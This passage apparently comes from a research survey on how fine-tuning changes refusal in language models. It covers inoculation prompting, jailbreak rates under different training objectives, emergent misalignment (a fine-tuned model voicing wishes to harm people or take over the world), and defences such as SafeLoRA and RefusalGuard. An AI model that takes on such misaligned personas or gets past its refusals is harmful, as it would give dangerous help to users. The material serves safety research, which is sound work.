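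Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies. Results varied widely between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt removed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back. The amount of hidden behaviour left after inoculation therefore depends heavily on the inoculation prompt and the training run.

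Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own replies, rather than another model's, made it less likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and a second model for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of replies, keeping the same request in the training prompt. Under that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on the other model's. After training on its own replies, it gave no harmful answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or an opposite one. The same approach did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

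In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts bring a behaviour back. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

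For each of many test prompts, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's hidden state just before its reply with its average hidden state on the training examples. The more similar the two were, the more often the harmful behaviour returned, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 when they instead measured how similar the test prompt's wording was to that of the training prompt. For a model trained to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for hidden states and −0.24 for wording. This could explain why a prompt that looks harmless or even opposite brings the behaviour back, but the evidence is correlational, because they did not change the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed too.

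Using an unusual training prompt does not reliably confine unwanted behaviour to that prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to an invented token with no ordinary meaning. The behaviour often still appeared when prompts replaced the token with English synonyms or negated the original instruction.

### How far a prompt can override training

Training sets a model's default behaviour, but a prompt can still make harmful behaviour more or less likely. Lyu and colleagues' safety prompt restored most of the refusals lost through training on mathematics, while in the inoculation experiments, the prompts used during training brought back behaviour that had almost disappeared by default. Nguyen and colleagues found both effects in the reasons Llama gave. The rate of harmful replies without a system prompt therefore doesn't show whether a prompt could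 bring out the behaviour or prevent it.

Prompts have less influence over behaviour that a model can't produce on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied three traits that its prompts did not reliably produce: writing French in a letter-shifting cipher, producing hate speech that a chat model refused to write, and flattering users in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting worked badly here because it depends on the prompt producing the trait during training.

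Researchers replaced the prompt used in inoculation prompting with a LoRA adapter already trained to show the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, trained a second one on the main task alongside it, and then discarded the first. This suppressed all three traits tested more effectively than inoculation prompting. In a wider comparison, the simplest version of the method also left fewer and weaker cues that could bring an unwanted trait back.

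The adapters' success suggests that training can produce behaviour where prompting fails, but the evidence covers only a limited set of prompts. The cipher is the most convincing case because it required a skill the model lacked. However, ordinary fine-tuning taught that skill slowly, and the encoded French was still poor after 50,000 examples. A more capable model with room to work out each letter might be able to use the cipher from a written description alone.

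## How fine-tuning for other purposes alters refusal

Most developers fine-tune a model for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as solving mathematics problems or writing in a company's style, and their data may contain no harmful requests and no refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), found that training on common harmless datasets could weaken safety anyway. Meta had recently released its Llama models and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, so many people outside the large companies could customise a capable chat model.

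Deliberately training a model on harmful material can remove most of its safeguards, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that harmless data did less damage. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a toxicity detector can filter out harmful examples but not ordinary instructions that weaken safety.

The usual fine-tuning loss has no term for preserving refusals, so a training step that makes a correct mathematics answer more likely reduces the loss even if it also makes refusals of harmful requests less likely. According to the routing explanation from Guo, Chen and colleagues, refusal depends on so few directions in the weights that a small step can be enough to weaken it.

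### The same training, three different results

Three groups trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested its safety. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) found severe damage, while *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found very little. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also found a low rate of harmful replies, even though it used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

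| Study | Test | Harmful replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Three public sets of harmful requests | 34% to 39% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources | 6.9%, up from 5.1% |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Harmful requests with five jailbreaks | 8.5%, averaged over different amounts of training |

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri got similar results when they trained the same model on medical questions or general instructions (33% to 40%), and slightly worse ones when they trained Gemma-2-2B on mathematics (39% to 46%). They don't give the original models' rates alongside these figures, but in another experiment in the paper the original Llama starts at 7%.

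Vennemeyer and colleagues' figure may be low because they trained lightly, with a low learning rate and at most 800,000 tokens, less than one pass through GSM8K. Light training can't explain Vishnubhotla and colleagues' low figure, because they trained for up to five passes. Differences in grading probably account for some of the gap. Vishnubhotla and colleagues counted replies that Llama Guard, a classifier made by Meta, flagged as unsafe. For models trained on general instructions, they also measured compliance, which was generally higher than the share of replies flagged as unsafe because a model can respond to a harmful request with something harmless.

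The high figures also warrant some caution. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri define exact match as stricter than accuracy, yet they report a higher score for exact match (83.5%) than for accuracy (81.0%) after mathematics training.

### Measuring safety together with capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from arbitrary training choices. A researcher may train for one pass at a fixed learning rate and then measure safety without checking whether the model has learned the task. Vishnubhotla's group proposes choosing the settings that give the best task accuracy and then measuring the safety of the resulting model, because that is the version a developer would keep.

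Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They used four LoRA settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, which gave them 400 versions to test. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then less common, while accuracy on the task mostly kept rising. By the last pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only the smallest Llama was worse on average. Testing after only one pass could therefore show damage that the finished model would not have. The researchers do not know why safety recovered.

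Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of longer training. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm after five passes through the training data than after one, while Lyu and colleagues saw harm generally increase with more passes. Most such experiments are run only once, with one group of settings, because repeating them is expensive.

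Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can also depend on the test set. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model to requests from SORRY-Bench, but more to a selection of clearly harmful requests from BeaverTails.

In some cases, a reported drop in safety was really a loss of general ability. Models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single letters as the training targets, began to answer safety questions with single letters too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, and the reported rate of unsafe replies for Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But a reply of "C" to a request for dangerous instructions doesn't provide any. Searching for refusal phrases would misclassify these replies in a similar way, because they contain no refusal.

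Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, alongside any safety score. High perplexity can indicate that the replies no longer make sense. This check would also help when comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, because a model that can only write single letters has not learned a new refusal policy.

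### Harmless training that increased refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can also appear to make a model safer. In experiments for their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with LoRA for one pass over 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 95% after it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's refusal rate barely changed, from 100% to 99%.

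When Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the same number of general instructions, the model became far less safe. So neither LoRA nor the kind of data is enough to explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite.

The models' starting points partly explain the results. The smaller Llama had complied with 18 of the 100 requests, so it had room to improve, while Qwen could only get worse. Llama's starting rate is uncertain, because Li and colleagues recorded 74% for the same untrained model in another experiment with 50 requests. Still, an increase of 13 in 100 is larger than chance would usually produce.

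The strength of the training may matter too. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiment, LoRA on 100 examples made Llama slightly safer, and only the larger dataset made it less safe. Li and colleagues may have measured the same early improvement if one pass at their settings changed their model only slightly. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety fall first and recover later, so there is no general rule about how much training is safe.

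The result could also come from how refusals were counted or from the training data. Li and colleagues counted refusals by keyword in related experiments. If they did so here, a model that switched from indirect refusals to stock phrases would seem to refuse more. Their Alpaca sample may also have contained a few refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues' training data had none, and their ten-example repair shows that a few refusals can have a large effect.

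Finding the cause would require changing the model, training settings, test and grader one at a time. The experiment also included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the trained Llama may have become more reluctant to answer in general.

### Training a model to stop refusing harmless requests

Suppose a hospital's assistant refuses ordinary questions about drug doses, and the developer fine-tunes it to answer them. Every training example is harmless, but each one trains the model to answer where it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether such training also leads models to answer harmful requests.

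A version of Lu, Xu and colleagues' formula suggests why it might. When the target is an answer, one training step on a request *x* changes the refusal score for another request *x*′ by about

−η K(*x*′, *x*) p

where η is the learning rate, K measures how strongly training on one request affects the other, and p is the probability that the model currently refuses *x*. If the model refuses a request 2% of the time, training it to answer hardly affects its refusal score. If it refuses 90% of the time, the effect is 45 times as large. Ordinary instructions, which the model already answers, should therefore do little damage through this route.

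Wang, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples did little to weaken refusal in their tests. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), Llama-3.1-8B's average score on harmful requests rose from 1.01 to 1.13. Training the model to answer harmless requests that it tended to refuse could also make it more likely to comply with harmful ones, but only if it initially refused many of the training requests and those requests did not share a superficial feature that let it learn a narrow exception.

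Results from three training sets show why both conditions matter. The model initially refused 91% of the requests in the first set, and after training on them it complied with 69% of a separate set of harmful requests. It initially refused 94% of the requests in the second set, but a superficial feature marked those requests, and after training it complied with only 5% of the harmful ones in the separate set. The third set had no such feature, but the model had initially refused only 33% of its requests, and compliance with the separate harmful requests reached 11%.

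In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on four datasets that had the same target answers but different shares of requests that the model initially refused. As that share rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the model's harm score after fine-tuning rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. They used only one random seed for each condition, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the individual scores. They selected the data to test their hypothesis, so the results don't show how often an ordinary customer dataset would have this effect.

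The damage would be easy to miss in tests on ordinary instructions. One model refused 3.5% of them after training, compared with 3.0% before, even though it had become much more willing to help with harmful requests. A developer who corrects false refusals by fine-tuning should therefore also test clearly harmful requests, and could include refusals of them in the training data. A system prompt that permits the hospital's questions may also make the model more permissive in general, but deleting the prompt reverses the change.

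### Six training objectives

Developers can also change the objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six objectives using LoRA with the same rank and learning rate. For each objective, the table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, averaged over training amounts from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

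| Objective | What the training does | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Makes the target answer more probable | 8.5% |
| Inoculation prompting | Same as SFT, but some prompts ask for unwanted behaviour | 10.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Same as SFT, with a label such as "safe" before each prompt | 9.5% |
| DPO | Favours a preferred answer over a rejected one | 9.1% |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Combines SFT with a preference for one answer over another | 6.8% |
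| KL-regularised training | Same as SFT, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 11.5% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective matters little with small amounts of training but a great deal with larger amounts. In their account, more training made models more vulnerable under SFT and DPO, while ORPO and the KL penalty limited the damage. The averages support only part of this. ORPO had the lowest rate, but its margin of error overlaps with that of SFT. The KL penalty had the highest rate, clearly above SFT. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins. The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001, so it may have restrained the model very little.

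Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 0.2 to 0.02 and that of the rejected answer from 0.1 to 0.001. The preferred answer goes from twice as probable as the rejected one to 20 times as probable, so DPO's loss, which depends only on this comparison, falls. But the model is now ten times less likely to give the preferred answer. ORPO's SFT term would penalise that drop, which may keep the model closer to its original behaviour.

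After 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeded with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but ORPO reached only 60.0% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Few developers would give up 13.5 percentage points of accuracy for such a small gain in safety.

The objectives also did not all use the same information. DPO and ORPO used unsafe replies as rejected answers, which showed the model directly what not to say. This was not enough by itself, since DPO did no better than SFT on the mathematics data. The main tests used jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence of how the objectives affect refusals of plainly worded requests.

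Vennemeyer and colleagues also asked the models questions designed to detect narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of correct mathematics, the models trained with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements expressing these traits. Those trained with ORPO and the KL penalty showed no measurable change. Narrow training can therefore alter answers unrelated to the task or to refusal.

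### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a more extreme form of this effect. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not do this, so the effect depended on the content of the code examples.

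The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. These questions are not harmful requests, so a model could refuse every request on HarmBench and still give alarming answers to them.

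Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both finish 240 sentences, three times each. When a sentence began with betrayal by a trusted person, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. A judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two versions' scores measured the effect of the insecure content.

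On the sentence test, misalignment in GPT-4o rose by 13.4 percentage points. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant difference with both random seeds. DeepSeek's average score was 3.1 points lower with one seed and 4.4 points lower with the other, and Qwen's was 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more models showed a significant difference with only one seed, and the other seven showed none.

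The two consistent cases were among the largest models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were generally more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, found no clear relationship with size across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reported rates well below 1% in a separate study of open-weight models. Narrow training can therefore change a model's defaults broadly, but often doesn't.

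Stopping training early may also prevent the change. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, while still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that eventually showed misalignment, the last unaffected version had learned 93% of the task on average, and as little as 75% in one run. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were not available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Stopping early might be the wrong choice for ordinary harmless data, since the rise in harmful replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured generally came in the first one or two passes through the data.

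Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code and harmful advice can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports 5.9% misaligned answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used explicitly misaligned code. Neither preference dataset was malicious. But a judge might give a low alignment score to a reply that is merely crude or strange. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed, and that every tested model's answers became less coherent.

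Prompting can produce a similarly broad change. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight harmful examples about finance or sports in a model's context and then asked unrelated questions. When the examples appeared as earlier replies by the assistant, 32% to 34% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% when the same text appeared as documents.

### Mixing in safety examples

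The simplest remedy is to add refusals of harmful requests to the training data. A small number can be enough because the push towards a refusal token grows as its probability falls. While the model gives that token a probability of 0.99, a safety example barely changes the weights. If training on mathematics lowers the probability to 0.5, the same example pushes it back up 50 times as hard.

Including safety examples in the fine-tuning data worked well with Lyu and colleagues' mathematics data, and Guo, Chen and colleagues got a similar result by adding the examples after fine-tuning. The main drawback is that too many safety examples can increase false refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues found.

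Quick repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in reply length. When the replies were of similar length, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned again and then realign them. Guo, Chen and colleagues' ten-example repair should be checked for the same effect, because refusals are usually much shorter than ordinary answers.

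### Projecting the update

Other remedies need no refusals in the training data. SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects an adapter after training. It subtracts the weights of the base model, which has had only pretraining, from those of the chat model. This difference is what chat and safety training changed, and SafeLoRA treats the directions in it as the safety subspace. For each adapted layer, it projects the LoRA update onto that subspace and compares the result with the original update. If the two differ too much, it replaces the update with the projection.

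SaLoRA, from 2025, works during training and does almost the reverse. It estimates which directions the model needs for safe behaviour and restricts the LoRA update to directions at right angles to them.

Suppose a layer's update is (0.6, 0.8) and both methods identify the first axis as the safety direction. SafeLoRA's projection is (0.6, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original update. If the threshold is 0.7, SafeLoRA replaces the update with this projection. SaLoRA would allow only (0, 0.8). The methods identify their directions differently in practice, but "protecting the safety subspace" can mean either keeping only the part of an update that lies in that subspace or removing that part. Either method can interfere with the task because each removes part of what the adapter would have learned.

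Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, choosing the best version by accuracy and, separately, by safety. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies.

| Model and task | Original | Most accurate LoRA | Most accurate SafeLoRA | Safest SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1%, 5.1% | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
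| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 44.4%, 6.8% | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

On mathematics, SafeLoRA halved Llama's harmful replies and lowered its accuracy by less than a point, and it improved both measures in Qwen. On science, even the most accurate SafeLoRA versions were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA. The safest Llama version for mathematics lost most of the accuracy gained in training, which readers would miss if they saw only its safety score.

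The evidence for SaLoRA is weaker. In Li and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, the smaller Llama refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA, a difference of four requests. Qwen refused 99% with either. Ordinary LoRA did no real damage in this test, so the test can't show whether SaLoRA prevents damage. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was explicitly harmful, Llama refused 4% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA and only 16% with SaLoRA, while Qwen refused 6% with ordinary LoRA and only 12% with SaLoRA.

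### Preserving the refusal directions

RefusalGuard protects hidden states instead of weights. Before training, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri find a small set of directions linked to refusal in the original model. They then freeze the model and train small edits to its hidden states at selected layers and token positions. If δ is one of these edits and P is the projection onto the refusal directions, the loss is

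L = task loss + λ × average of ‖Pδ‖²

If the only refusal direction lies along the first axis, an edit of (0.3, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.09, while an edit of (0, 0.8) has none. Training can therefore change the hidden state without penalty as long as the change has no component along the refusal directions. The setting λ controls the weight of this penalty.

After mathematics training, RefusalGuard reduced compliance with harmful requests from 34–39% to 4–5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39–46% to 5–7% in Gemma-2-2B. Mathematics accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with LoRA in Llama and 3.7 points lower in Gemma. The results on medical questions and general instructions were similar.

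The penalty itself seems to reduce compliance. In a separate test on Llama, editing hidden states with λ at zero gave a compliance rate of 41%. Raising λ to 0.1 reduced that to 12% and lowered the task score from 78.1% to 77.2%. At 0.5, compliance fell to 7% and the task score to 74.9%.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also report a measure that is less favourable to RefusalGuard, the share of replies rated at or near the highest level of harmfulness. In the Llama trained on mathematics, this share fell from 42% with LoRA to 24% with RefusalGuard on one set of requests, AdvBench, while compliance fell much further, from 36% to 3.5%. It is hard to see how 24% of replies could be severely harmful if the model complied with only 3.5% of requests, so at least one of the graders must be unreliable here.

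The penalty also applies only to edits made on the training data, so it doesn't directly prevent a change that appears only on harmful requests. None of the safety tests used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they can't show whether RefusalGuard preserves the model's original balance between refusing and answering or makes the model refuse more.

Neither Asif and Mohammadi Amiri nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared these methods with the less demanding remedy from Lyu and colleagues, which is to fine-tune without a safety prompt and add one afterwards.
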